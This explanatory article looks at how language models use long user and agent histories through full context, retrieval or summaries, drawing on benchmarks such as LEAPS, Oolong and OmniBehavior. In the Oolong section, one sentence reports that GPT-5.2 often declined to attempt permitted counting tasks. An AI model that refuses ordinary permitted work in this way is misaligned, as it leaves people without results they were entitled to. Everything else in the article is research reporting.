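# Long interaction histories in language models and what summarising or retrieving them loses

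## Interaction histories and three ways to give them to a model

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces more of it. People first used these models mostly for single requests. Companies and researchers now also give them long records of one person's behaviour and ask, for example, which product a customer will buy next or what advice suits someone's working week. Assistants that keep information about their user between sessions depend on similar records, as do software agents (models that take actions, such as running commands or filling in forms) when a later step depends on an earlier one.

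An interaction history is the time-ordered record of what a user or an AI agent did and said, kept without a fixed structure. A behavioural log is an interaction history made up of actions, such as views, clicks and orders, rather than statements. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, worked with logs from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. One man over fifty left these entries there within two and a half hours, slightly shortened:

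- 9 October 2025, 10:16. Video about stone-ground flour, 29 seconds long. Watched for 55 seconds, with rewinding, to the end.
- 9 October 2025, 11:06. Video about a food-delivery robot in a hotel, 71 seconds long. Watched to the end.
- 9 October 2025, 12:45. Video about software that bills its users without asking, 38 seconds long. Watched for 1 second.

At 13:23 he went from his order list to a page selling stone-ground flour. He did not add it to his cart, and the log doesn't record why.

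Unlike a document, an interaction log has no author deciding what belongs in it, so it fills up with accidental touches and videos left running. Chen and colleagues deleted a median of 91 such records per user, and the cleaned histories still averaged 8,143 actions over three months, few of which bear on any one question. Users also don't state their preferences in a log. In *BehaviorMem*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) study shopping logs from the marketplace Taobao and point out that a log records what people did but not why, and that the evidence is scattered across many products and visits.

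The frequency, conditions and order of events all matter in such a record. A person may like food videos in general but skip every restaurant review. Someone else may have had a habit for two months and dropped it after some event, so the total count is high but the right prediction is that they won't do it again. Chen and colleagues report that human annotators reading the same logs tended to miss both kinds of pattern, because they were distracted by behaviour that was more frequent but less informative.

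A pattern is a regularity that shows only across many entries, such as how often something happens under a given condition. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) distinguish pattern learning from recall and state tracking in *LEAPS*, a set of tests for models that read very long inputs. In recall, the answer is a fact somewhere in the text. In state tracking, the model applies a series of changes to a known starting point, as when someone follows a ball under shuffled cups. For pattern learning, they assume that each observed outcome y comes from an unknown probability distribution p(y | x), where x is the situation. The model sees many pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and has to predict the outcome for a new situation. More pairs should make this easier, but the models' scores tended to fall once the inputs became long.

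### Tokens, context windows and the three routes

Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (Hayashi and Shin, 2026) used chat histories of about 32,000 tokens, averaging 156,594 characters, or roughly five characters per token. Different models split text differently, so token counts are only comparable within one system. Inputs counted as 512,000 tokens in the LEAPS tests often exceed 600,000 for other models. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once, including its own output. Yen and colleagues prepared inputs of a million tokens but did not run them, to leave the models room to reason.

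The simplest way to use a history, called the full history setting, is to place the original entries in the model's input, up to a stated length. Nothing within that length is lost, but the model has to reread all of it for every question and may still use entries incorrectly. In *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B all 150 steps of a software agent's log and asked how often each type of action occurred. It got five of the eight counts wrong. In a more controlled test, models given full logs counted correctly every time when there were 14 events to count, and 80% of the time when there were 53.

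Retrieval means searching the stored entries for those most similar to the question and giving the model only those. An embedding model, which is much smaller than a chat model, turns each entry into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It does the same to the question. The system then scores every entry against the question, ranks them and returns the top k, where k is a number that the designer fixes. *According to Me* (2026), a paper on answering questions from personal records, writes this as

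E = TopK₍ₘ ∈ 𝓜₎ ⟨φ_q(q), φ_m(m)⟩

Here q is the question, m is one entry in the store 𝓜, φ_q and φ_m are functions that turn q and m into vectors, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is larger when two vectors point the same way. E is the set of entries given to the model. In a variant, Hayashi and Shin split the history into sentences and keep those most similar to the request, up to 8,000 characters (about 5% of the history), in their original order.

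The remaining way is to give the model something shorter, prepared in advance. A summary is a text that a model writes to replace the history. An extracted memory is a store of short facts or claims that a model draws from the history and keeps up to date. *On the Structural Memory of LLM Agents* (Zeng, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes two common forms for such claims: short sentences that each hold one fact, and triples such as ⟨customer; orders; noodles⟩. The memory builder is the model that writes the memory, and the reader is the model that later answers from it, which may be the same model. Many systems also consolidate, merging or rewriting stored entries into more general statements. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats consolidation as a regular stage in the life cycle of a memory, alongside deletion.

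Wang and colleagues write the updating step as Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, Bₜ). The new memory Mₜ depends only on the old memory Mₜ₋₁ and the latest batch of behaviour Bₜ, not on any question asked later. A builder working this way cannot recover a detail that an earlier update dropped unless somebody kept the original entries.

Searching a history and summarising it differ mainly in when the selection happens. A retrieval system selects text after it has the question and leaves the rest of the store available for the next one, whereas a summary builder selects before it has the question. Hayashi and Shin show one case in which this mattered. A user asked about fine lines and uneven skin tone, and the right answer depended on the user's preference for modern skincare over traditional remedies. Retrieval returned the user's own remark about modern formulations. The summary, which was about the same length,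 focused on the user's interest in art and omitted the remark. Two different models answered correctly from the retrieved sentences and wrongly from the summary.

That example was one question out of 180, picked to illustrate the difference, and the two methods scored about the same over the whole set. Retrieval can miss relevant remarks that share no words with the request, such as a remark about night shifts when the user asks for a morning routine. At 8,000 characters, Hayashi and Shin's search found at least one relevant sentence for only 61% of the questions.

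### A constructed example: one hundred lunches

Suppose a log holds 100 lunch orders by one person, along with each day's calendar. The person had an early meeting on 20 of those days.

| | Noodles | Something else | Days | Share with noodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early meeting | 16 | 4 | 20 | 80% |
| No early meeting | 8 | 72 | 80 | 10% |
| All days | 24 | 76 | 100 | 24% |

The pattern is 80% on one kind of day and 10% on the other. A model with the full history in its input has all the information it needs to find this, but it must still compare the two kinds of day and count correctly.

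A summarising model might write "orders noodles about a quarter of the time", which is true but omits the link to early meetings. A reader with only this sentence does best by predicting "no noodles" every day, which is right on 76 days of 100 but on only 4 of the 20 early-meeting days. A reader who also knew about the link would be right on 88 days, including 16 of those 20.

A more skilled reader can't fix this. A second person might order noodles on 5 of 20 early-meeting days and on 19 of 80 others. That is also 24 lunches out of 100, so the same sentence fits, even though this person's orders have no real link to meetings. *KVMem* (2026), a paper about long agent sessions on home computers, makes the general argument that if two different histories lead to the same summary, a model that has only the summary must treat them alike, so it fails on any question whose answer depends on the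 difference.

Retrieval fails on the same log in another way. A search for the ten entries closest to "noodles" returns ten noodle orders, perhaps six or seven of them from early-meeting days. Neither the 80% nor the 10% can be worked out from these entries, because they include no days without noodles. Raising k to 24 brings in every noodle order but still none of the other days. A search for "early meeting" would do better, but only someone who already suspected the link would think to run it.

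Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), who sell a competing kind of memory, point out in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* that similarity search finds entries about a topic but does not test whether a condition holds or whether something is absent. Li (2026), in *User as Code*, measured the effect on questions that require totals or averages over a user's records. Two memory systems that rely on retrieval answered 6% and 43% correctly. Li's own system, which turns the conversation into structured records and runs a small program over them, reached 99%. Li also designed the test, so the margin deserves some caution. However, a control model that received all the raw records and could run code over them scored 100%, which suggests that complete records and exact counting mattered more than Li's format.

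One kind of failure is a generic output, an answer or prediction that would suit almost anyone and does not use this person's record. An example is the lunch suggestion "Try something warm and filling after a busy morning". A generic output may be correct, so it is hard to spot from scores alone. Hayashi and Shin wrote four-choice questions from conversations, and two models answered about half of them correctly without seeing any conversation, against 25% for guessing. Careful experiments therefore include a run with no history. Chen and colleagues describe the same tendency in predictions of behaviour, where models drift towards what they call a "positive average person".

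A hallucinated pattern is a regularity or interest in a model's output that the record does not support, such as "orders noodles when it rains" for a person whose log shows no such link. Petrov and colleagues describe how, for single facts, a model generates a plausible value when the evidence is missing, and later answers build on that value if the system stores it.

### Why the builder cannot write down every condition

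A better summary could have noted the early meetings. With 30 recorded attributes per day (weekday, weather, meetings, hours of sleep and so on), a table covering each condition for noodles would need only 30 rates. But patterns can also depend on combinations, such as an early meeting on a rainy day, and 30 attributes make 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Those counts are for noodles alone, and a real log also covers taxis, films and messages, any of which somebody may ask about later.

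Computer scientists studied this problem in databases well before language models. In *Space Lower Bounds for Itemset Frequency Sketches*, Liberty, Mitzenmacher and colleagues (2014) consider a table whose rows are records and whose columns are yes-or-no attributes. They ask how small a summary can be if it must give the approximate frequency of any combination of k attributes. The simple options are to keep the whole table, store the answer for every combination, or keep a random sample of the rows. They prove that for some tables, no summary does essentially better than a random sample of the same size. This is a worst-case result, and people's habits are more regular than the tables in such proofs, so a good summary of a real log can beat a sample, though this isn't guaranteed.

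A random sample keeps information that retrieval discards. Thirty lunches chosen at random would include about 6 from early-meeting days, about 5 of them with noodles, and about 24 from other days, 2 or 3 of them with noodles. Both rates can be estimated from this sample, though the estimates would be noisy because it is small.

In *What to Keep, What to Forget*, a survey of methods for shrinking what models store, Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) estimate how much extra memory is needed when the question isn't known in advance. Their estimate is roughly the question's entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify which question came up. For 435 equally likely questions that is less than 9 bits, which looks much too low for this case, because a memory that has to be ready for any of 435 unrelated rates needs to hold something about each of them.

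Listing more conditions also adds more coincidences to the memory. If none of the 435 pairs had anything to do with noodles, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 22 of them. A reader could not tell these from the real pattern if the builder recorded every apparent link without the counts behind it.

### An upper limit, and why a shorter text can still win

Information theory states the loss in one line:

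I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; H)

H is the history, M is a memory that a builder makes from H alone, and Y is the person's future behaviour. I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula, known as the data processing inequality, means that M cannot hold more information than H about what the person will do. This limit applies to summaries, extracted facts and anything else a builder can compute from the history.

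If the observed rates are the true ones and the forecaster can see tomorrow's calendar, knowing only "24%" leaves 0.80 bits of uncertainty about each lunch. Knowing "80% with an early meeting, 10% without" leaves 0.52 bits on average, so summarising the history as "24%" loses 0.28 bits per lunch.

The words "from H alone" matter because a builder is itself a language model and may add general knowledge to the memory, for instance that people who buy prams soon buy nappies. If that is right and the reader did not already know it, the memory can hold something about the future that the history did not. An addition that is wrong for this person is a hallucinated pattern.

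The inequality concerns the information present in a text. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measures how much of it particular readers can use. For a given class of readers, it defines usable information as the improvement in their best possible prediction of Y when they have the text. For example, an encrypted message and its plain version are worth the same to a reader with unlimited computing power, but an ordinary reader learns almost nothing from the encrypted version and a great deal from the plain one. Decrypting the message adds usable information but no information in the usual sense. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, reconciles the two results. Processing a text creates no new information but can make what is already there easier to use.

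The lunch table helps in this way. Its four counts contain far less information than 100 dated orders with calendars, but a model that tends to miscount long lists will predict noodles better from the table. Yang and colleagues measured a similar gain on questions about agent logs. When a program did the counting and added the result to the reader's input, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 93.8%.

Irrelevant text can also lower a model's accuracy by itself. When Hayashi and Shin gave their models only the passage that revealed the relevant preference, 1.1% of the history, accuracy was 15.6 points higher than with the full history, which contained the same passage. The benchmark's makers had marked that passage knowing which preference each question depended on, so someone building a system in advance could not count on matching this gain.

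A summary can therefore beat the full history in an experiment without violating the inequality, because the model reading them made poor use of the longer text. In the theory of Xu and colleagues, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information once the class of readers includes every possible one, and a shortened history can then at best tie with the original. So a summary that helps one model may hold back a stronger one that could have found the pattern in the original entries.

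## Learning patterns from a full record in the LEAPS tests

A model that receives the full history may still miss a pattern in it. Yen and colleagues tested this in LEAPS, where models read the whole record, so no summary or search step can explain a failure.

LEAPS has twelve tasks, six on state tracking and six on pattern learning. Yen and colleagues also ran the models on older recall tests for comparison. In a recall test, a model might have to find the value for one key in a very long list, and a longer list only adds more text to ignore. State tracking gets harder with length because every step matters. The cups task has 100 tables with five cups and three balls each, and a model that misses one swap may have a ball in the wrong place from then on. The state stays small, though, so a person with pen and paper could get every answer right at any length.

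In pattern learning, a longer record provides more evidence. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 60% of the time. An estimate of that rate from n rounds has a standard error (the typical size of the mistake) of √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), which is about 5 percentage points after 100 rounds and 1.2 points after 1,600. Sixteen times as much evidence cuts the error to a quarter, and going from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens is the same sixteenfold increase. A reader that uses every entry should therefore do better on longer records, as long as the player's habits stay the same.

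### The six pattern tasks

Rock-paper-scissors is the most controlled of the six because Yen and colleagues programmed the players and so know the true probability of every move. Some players draw their moves from fixed probabilities. Some become more likely to repeat a move that has just won and to switch after a loss, and others do the opposite. An adversarial player finds its opponent's most common move over the last m rounds and plays the move that beats it. Yen and colleagues set m and the strength of each habit at random. The model reads a history of games between two players and must estimate the probabilities of each player's next move.

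A player who repeats winning moves may use rock, paper and scissors about equally often overall and still be much more likely to play rock just after winning with it. As with the lunches and the early meetings, the reader has to split the record by condition to find the useful rate.

The chess task uses games that real people played on Lichess, a chess website, in the first five months of 2026. Yen and colleagues kept players with at least 100 games, including at least one at a rating of 2800, which is very high for the site. The model reads a player's recent games in order, with the time left after each move, and then must name the player's next move in an unfinished game. The position comes from turn 20 or later, and the player had not met it before in those months, so the model cannot look the answer up and has to work from the player's style. However, a model that knows chess well could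 also score with a generic output, by naming a good move that many strong players would choose. Yen and colleagues mention a comparison with a chess engine as a way to separate the two, but leave it for later work.

For the ranking task, they invented area chairs, the people at a scientific conference who decide between papers on the basis of reviews. Each chair has five hidden weights between 0 and 1, for novelty, significance, soundness, presentation and reproducibility. Each paper has five reviews, and each review gives a score from 1 to 5 on every quality. The model never sees these numbers. It reads stock phrases that stand for them, in shuffled order. The chair's opinion of a paper p is

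s(p) = w · r̄(p)

where w is the list of weights and r̄(p) is the paper's average score on each quality. A chair who weights novelty at 0.9 and soundness at 0.3 gives 4.2 points to a paper with 4 for novelty and 2 for soundness, and 3.0 points to a paper with those scores reversed. (The other qualities are left out here.) The model sees how the chair ranked earlier papers and has to rank new ones, so it must infer the weights from the order alone.

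In the other three tasks, the model makes forecasts. In the first, it predicts which of five ranges the next market movement will fall into, using anonymous numerical data from a Jane Street competition on Kaggle, a data-science contest website. In the second, it makes the same kind of prediction from social media posts about an asset. The third uses questions about world events from ForecastBench, a public collection, dated 24 May 2026. The model gets news articles for each question, along with earlier questions and their outcomes, and gives a probability that the answer will be yes.

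### Reading the scores against naive baselines

All the scores run from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.7 can be good on one task and worthless on another. In rock-paper-scissors, the score is 1 minus the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

H(p, q) = √(1 − Σᵢ √(pᵢ qᵢ))

Take a player whose true rates are 0.6 for rock, 0.3 for paper and 0.1 for scissors. A forecaster who has learned nothing and answers one third for each gets

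Σᵢ √(pᵢ qᵢ) = (√0.6 + √0.3 + √0.1) / √3 ≈ 0.946

so H is √0.054, or about 0.23, and the score is 0.77. Someone who counted 100 rounds of this player would score about 0.95, so most of the scale is already used up before any learning starts. Overconfidence is expensive as well. A forecaster who correctly spots that rock is the favourite and gives it a probability of 1 scores only 0.53, well below the uniform guess. The value of the uniform guess also depends on the player, and it drops to 0.35 when the next move is certain.

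Yen and colleagues therefore give naive baselines, simple strategies that ignore most of the record. The averages below cover all 30 models at six input lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Task | Score | Naive baseline | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1 minus Hellinger distance | One third for each move | 0.48 |
| Chess | Share of moves predicted exactly | A random legal move | 0.12 |
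| Review ranking | Ranking quality, mostly for the top places | The order in which the papers appear | 0.37 |
| Kaggle market data | Share correct out of five options | Always the middle option (0.20) | 0.23 |
| Social media and markets | Share correct out of five options | Always the middle option (0.20) | 0.23 |
| World events | 1 minus the squared error of the probability | The market price, or 50% if there is none | 0.71 |

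These averages include weak models and runs in which a model gave no usable answer, so they understate what the best models can do. Still, the forecasting results are poor. Answering 50% to every question about world events gives a squared error of 0.25 each time and a score of 0.75, which is higher than the average model's. On the two market tasks, the models scored three points above a fixed answer. Market movements are very hard to predict from any data, so these tasks may contain few patterns to learn, and a low score on them is weak evidence that a model cannot learn patterns. Market scores also correlated only weakly with scores on the other tasks, whereas models that did well at chess tended to do well at rock-paper-scissors and world events too.

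### What happened as the record got longer

The 30 models were 25 that anyone can download and five commercial ones from mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Yen and colleagues ran the downloadable models on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and the commercial ones on inputs of up to 512,000. They used 300 problems per task for the downloadable models but only 50 for the commercial ones because of the cost, so small differences between commercial models mean little.

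Recall was close to the maximum. In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that the models of the time used facts at the beginning or end of a long input better than facts in the middle. By 2026 the commercial models found nearly all such facts even at 512,000 tokens, and the better downloadable models scored above 90% at 128,000. These models did not do as well at learning patterns. For example, Qwen3.5-35B-Base's recall rose from 95.9% to 98.1% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, while its pattern learning fell to the level of the naive baselines.

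To average tasks with such different scales, Yen and colleagues converted each score x to z = (x − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for that task over all models and lengths. A z of 1 is one standard deviation above the average. The pattern-learning results for some of the models were:

| | 8K tokens | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
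| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.51 | 1.41 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Gemma-4-31B, instruction-tuned | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, base | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, thinking | −0.44 | −0.67 | −1.01 | −1.26 |
| Naive baselines | 0.13 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

Some of the stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash, improved at moderate lengths and then declined. Only 4 of the 30 models had a higher pattern score at 128,000 tokens than at 8,000. The commercial models lost much less than they did in state tracking, where Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 2.04 to 0.52. But a flat score is also disappointing, because the model had sixteen times as much text to learn from and did no better.

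Results at different input lengths are not fully comparable. In the ranking task, longer inputs also contain more papers to rank, which probably explains why the naive baselines' scores also fell slightly. Relative to those baselines, Claude Opus 4.8 improved a little from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. In the world-events task, longer inputs include more news articles for each question, many of which may be irrelevant. The argument that more text means more evidence applies best to rock-paper-scissors and chess.

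Scores on LEAPS as a whole, including state tracking, fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Some scores collapsed at 128,000 tokens because the input and output together exceeded what many models can hold. The output included up to 16,000 extra tokens that Yen and colleagues allowed for reasoning by thinking models (those trained to write out long reasoning before they answer). Qwen3-8B-Base fell to zero even on recall. The milder declines of models whose recall stayed intact, such as Qwen3.5-35B-Base, are better evidence of a real weakness in learning patterns.

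Thinking often lowered scores. The thinking versions of Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-30B scored below their base versions, which have not been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. For Qwen, the gap was more than a standard deviation on pattern learning at 128,000 tokens. Many thinking models used up their whole token allowance without giving an answer. When Yen and colleagues varied the allowance from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, scores sometimes improved up to 16,000 but levelled off after that, and chess scores at 128,000 tokens got slightly worse. This does not show that reasoning is harmful in general, since the commercial models also reason and took the top places.

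Another problem was that a model could accept a false rule after checking only a few entries. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, had a 128,000-token record of market data, in which each entry listed numerical features and the market movement that followed. In its reasoning, the model considered whether the movement was the last number in the feature list, and found that this fitted the first two entries. It then took the last number of the new case, 0.7434, and chose the matching option, E. The right answer was C. The rule was a hallucinated pattern, like the unsupported interests that models write into user profiles, except that here the entries that could have refuted it were all in the model's input. Yen and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often models make this mistake.

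### Whether a program can do the counting

Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code for state tracking, because they wanted to measure what a model can do by itself and because much real material is too unstructured for a script. In the pattern tasks, the models also answered a single prompt without running a program. A company that predicts its customers' orders, however, could use code. For the rock-paper-scissors task, a short script could tabulate each player's moves by the result of the previous round. The stock phrases in the ranking task come from a fixed list, so a program could turn them back into scores and fit the five weights. LEAPS did not test models with such programs, but there is evidence from tests of counting over long texts.

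In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) joined short texts, such as messages that are either spam or not, into inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens and attached a user and a date to each text. The questions are about the whole collection, such as which label is most common, how one user's messages divide between labels, or whether a label became more frequent after a certain date. They removed items that two smaller models both got wrong, so each remaining item is easy to label on its own. Even so, most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens.

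Bertsch and colleagues then wrote the correct label next to each item, so the models only had to find the relevant entries and add them up. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points. The models' main difficulty was therefore tallying, which fits the miscounted agent logs that Yang and colleagues reported. More reasoning was again of limited use. Higher effort helped GPT-5-nano on short inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer in 56.3% of a sample of its attempts, and GPT-5.2 often declined to try.

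According to *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026), code returns exact totals if the model writes it correctly and it receives the relevant records. Oolong is difficult because the labels are not in the text. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) used a part of Oolong made up of short questions, which must be sorted by the kind of answer they call for, such as an entity or an abbreviation. No keyword marks these categories reliably. They stored the text in a Python session, where GPT-5 could examine it by writing code, and compared this with a version in which the code could also send pieces of the text to a smaller model and collect the replies. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on a wider set of Oolong questions. In their system, a script starts many separate agents,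 each with its own tools and a share of the entries. They took their scores for direct reading and for a single coding agent from other researchers' earlier work.

| GPT-5 on Oolong, score in % | Zhang and colleagues: 50 questions, 131K tokens | Lumer and colleagues: 199 questions, 1K to 4M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the text directly | 44.0 | 59.2 |
| Uses code alone | 36.0 | 71.8 |
| Uses code that also calls models or agents on pieces | 56.0 | 81.4 |

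The two studies give different results for code alone. The longest inputs in the wider set far exceed the 272,000 tokens that GPT-5 can take in, which puts direct reading at a disadvantage there, and the coding agent was also a more developed system. The narrower test has only 50 questions, so its eight-point gap amounts to about four of them. On both sets, the best result came from having models judge the separate entries and a program combine the judgements. Models that read the record directly are weakest at tallying. Models that had only code tended to sort the entries by keywords, so the program correctly added up wrong labels.

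These numbers come from an August 2025 model, and a stronger one scores higher. Lumer and colleagues' system reached 89.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-5, it got only 69.3% on questions that ask for a number, compared with more than 86% on questions about labels, users and comparisons. An answer that is off by one gets 0.75 of a point and one that is off by two gets 0.56, so a few mislabelled entries are enough to lose a lot of credit.

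Working through code can also lower accuracy. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated Zhang and colleagues' experiment with other models, on 20 questions of up to 65,000 tokens. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% when it read the text directly and 60.0% when it used code and calls to itself. Some of its answers failed because it returned program code instead of a number. Wang also reports that DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0% to 42.1%, but the zero came from answers in the wrong format, so the increase was not a gain in counting.

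The other half of Oolong uses transcripts of real conversation from a long-running Dungeons & Dragons show, with questions such as how many spells of a certain kind the players cast. Fans of the show had counted these events by hand. When Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and code, with up to five steps per question, it scored about 16 points lower on one transcript and almost 18 points lower on two than when it read the transcripts directly. Players discuss the same event over many turns, come back to it later and sometimes revise what happened, so counting mentions of a spell does not give the number of times somebody cast it. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains agents to split such transcripts among copies of themselves. It describes string matching or printing selected parts as the alternative for a single agent that cannot hold the text.

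A behavioural log falls between these cases. Clicks and orders come with a time, a type of action and often a product category, all of which a program can count exactly. It is less clear whether a user watched a video out of interest or left it running, or whether two differently named products met the same need, so a person or a model has to judge each entry before the counting starts. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), who develop a coding agent called Volt, describe a system in *LCM* that divides the work this way. A model processes each item separately and returns its result in a fixed format, and an ordinary script computes the totals. They report that this usually works better than having a model compute the totals too.

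None of this determines which rates the program should compute. A script can correctly find that a rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move a third of the time and still miss the player's habit of repeating a winning move. A computer can quickly check every pair of conditions, but this also turns up coincidences, as with the 435 pairs in the lunch example. Code helps most reliably in checking a rule that a model has already proposed. Testing the rule that GPT-OSS-120B inferred from two entries against all the others would have taken a few lines of code.

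## Predicting app users' next actions in OmniBehavior

In April 2026, Chen and colleagues released OmniBehavior, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for comparing models) that measures how well models predict what real users do next. These users don't follow programmed rules, unlike the rock-paper-scissors players in LEAPS, whose rules a reader could have learned by using every entry. The data comes from the same Kuaishou logs as the example of the man who watched a video about stone-ground flour and then opened a page selling it.

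The logs cover 200 users from 1 September to 30 November 2025 and five parts of the app, or scenarios: short videos, live streams, advertisements, shopping (including chats with customer service) and search. They record 22 kinds of action, from watching and liking to sending a streamer a gift or buying a product. All of a user's entries form one sequence in time order. Each entry describes the item in words, such as its title, length, number of likes and any text recognised in the picture or soundtrack. The models receive these descriptions but not the video, so they lack information such as whether the presenter was dull.

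Chen and colleagues report 2.12 million interactions in total and an average of 8,143 actions per user, but 200 users at that average would give only about 1.63 million actions. Counting some interactions as two actions, as when someone watches a video and likes it, would not explain the gap, because it would make the action total the higher one. The median of 91 deleted records per user is also too small to explain it, unless some users lost far more. Histories range from 50 actions to more than 100,000, so the average describes few users.

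OmniBehavior groups candidate users by age and gender, activity level, interests and favourite scenarios, then selects the person closest to the centre of each group instead of choosing users at random. An unusual type of user therefore counts as much as a common one.

### The prediction task and its three scores

A model receives a short profile p (for example, a man over fifty with a partner and children), the user's earlier behaviour H, and a description cₜ of the current situation. It has to predict the user's response:

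ŷₜ = f(H, cₜ, p)

A user's history H is a list of pairs (c₁, a₁), …, (cₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), each giving a situation and what the user did in it. OmniBehavior has 6,000 prediction tasks, spread over time and across scenarios. In the main runs, the models received only the most recent 32,000 tokens of H. For one user that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, even 48,000 tokens covered only the last five days. The main results for heavy users therefore come from a small, recent part of a three-month record.

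Some tasks ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user will like this video. Their score is F1:

F1 = 2 × TP / (P + A)

The score is 2TP / (P + A), where TP is the number of correct "yes" answers, P is how often the model answered yes, and A is how often the user really acted. Suppose a user likes 50 videos out of 1,000. A model that answers yes 500 times and correctly predicts 40 of the 50 likes scores 80 / 550, or 0.15. A model that answers yes only 50 times and correctly predicts 15 likes scores 30 / 100, or 0.30. Predicting too much activity therefore lowers the score, even when the model identifies more of the real likes.

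Low F1 scores should also be compared with a baseline. If users act on one item in ten, a program that always answers yes scores about 18 out of 100, and Qwen3-235B scored 18.26 on videos. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues partly balanced the answers in the test, so the share of "yes" may not be one in ten.

In the second kind of task, the model predicts how long the user will watch a video. The score is 100 × (1 − NMAE), where NMAE is the average error divided by the video's length. If someone leaves a 60-second video after 6 seconds and the model predicted 30 seconds, the error is 24 / 60, or 0.4, and the score is 60.

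In the third kind, the model writes the user's next message to customer service. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares it with the real message and gives marks from 1 to 10 for having the same intention, sounding like the user, using only what the user could know, and meaning the same thing. This judge is also one of the eleven models in the test. *OmniSimulator* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by largely the same group, compared the judge's marks on 800 messages with those of two other models and found correlations of 0.93 and 0.85. Three people also marked 50 messages from each of four systems without knowing which system wrote them. The judge gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 2.6 points more than the people did, and the other three systems 0.6 to 1.7 points more. Any favouritism is small compared with the 17-point gap between the best model and human annotators on this task.

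### How the models compared with people

The overall score is the plain average of six task scores, four of which are F1 scores. The table shows five of the eleven models.

| | Human annotators | Claude Opus 4.5 | GLM-4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos, yes/no | 50.21 | 33.05 | 26.86 | 18.85 | 31.54 | 18.26 |
| Videos, watch time | 68.83 | 64.19 | 64.43 | 65.95 | 65.01 | 62.38 |
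| Live streams | 46.79 | 31.70 | 28.97 | 25.00 | 28.63 | 23.84 |
| Ads | 54.76 | 51.16 | 40.34 | 42.77 | 33.60 | 23.19 |
| Shopping, yes/no | 41.46 | 29.98 | 32.90 | 36.13 | 29.32 | 19.22 |
| Customer service messages | 74.63 | 57.21 | 55.25 | 54.26 | 46.29 | 45.74 |
| Overall | 56.11 | 44.55 | 41.46 | 40.49 | 39.07 | 32.11 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the eleven models, 11.6 points below the human annotators. It almost matched them on advertisements and watch time but fell far behind on likes, comments and customer messages. Watch-time scores varied little, with the annotators off by 31% of the video's length on average and the models in the table by 34% to 38%. All eleven models came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher.

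The annotators were three people with master's degrees in engineering who answered 100 tasks from each scenario. They had the same text as the models, but could also search it. They didn't know the users, so their score of 56.11 is a reference point, not the best possible score. Some of their mistakes came from treating one kind of behaviour as evidence of another. They expected people who watched many beauty videos to buy beauty products, and people who watched for hours to like and comment a lot, but those users often didn't.

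### What a user's own record adds

To test whether the models used a person's own history, Chen and colleagues ran two Qwen models with that history, with no history, and with another user's history. They kept the profile and the description of the current situation the same.

One of the measures in OmniBehavior was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case in which the user acted higher than a randomly chosen case in which the user did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

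| | Own history | No history | Another user's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, AUC | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B, F1 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Second Qwen model, AUC | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Second Qwen model, F1 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Without the record, both models performed close to chance, even though they still had the person's age and gender and the item's popularity. The Kuaishou record therefore contains information about the individual, and the models used some of it.

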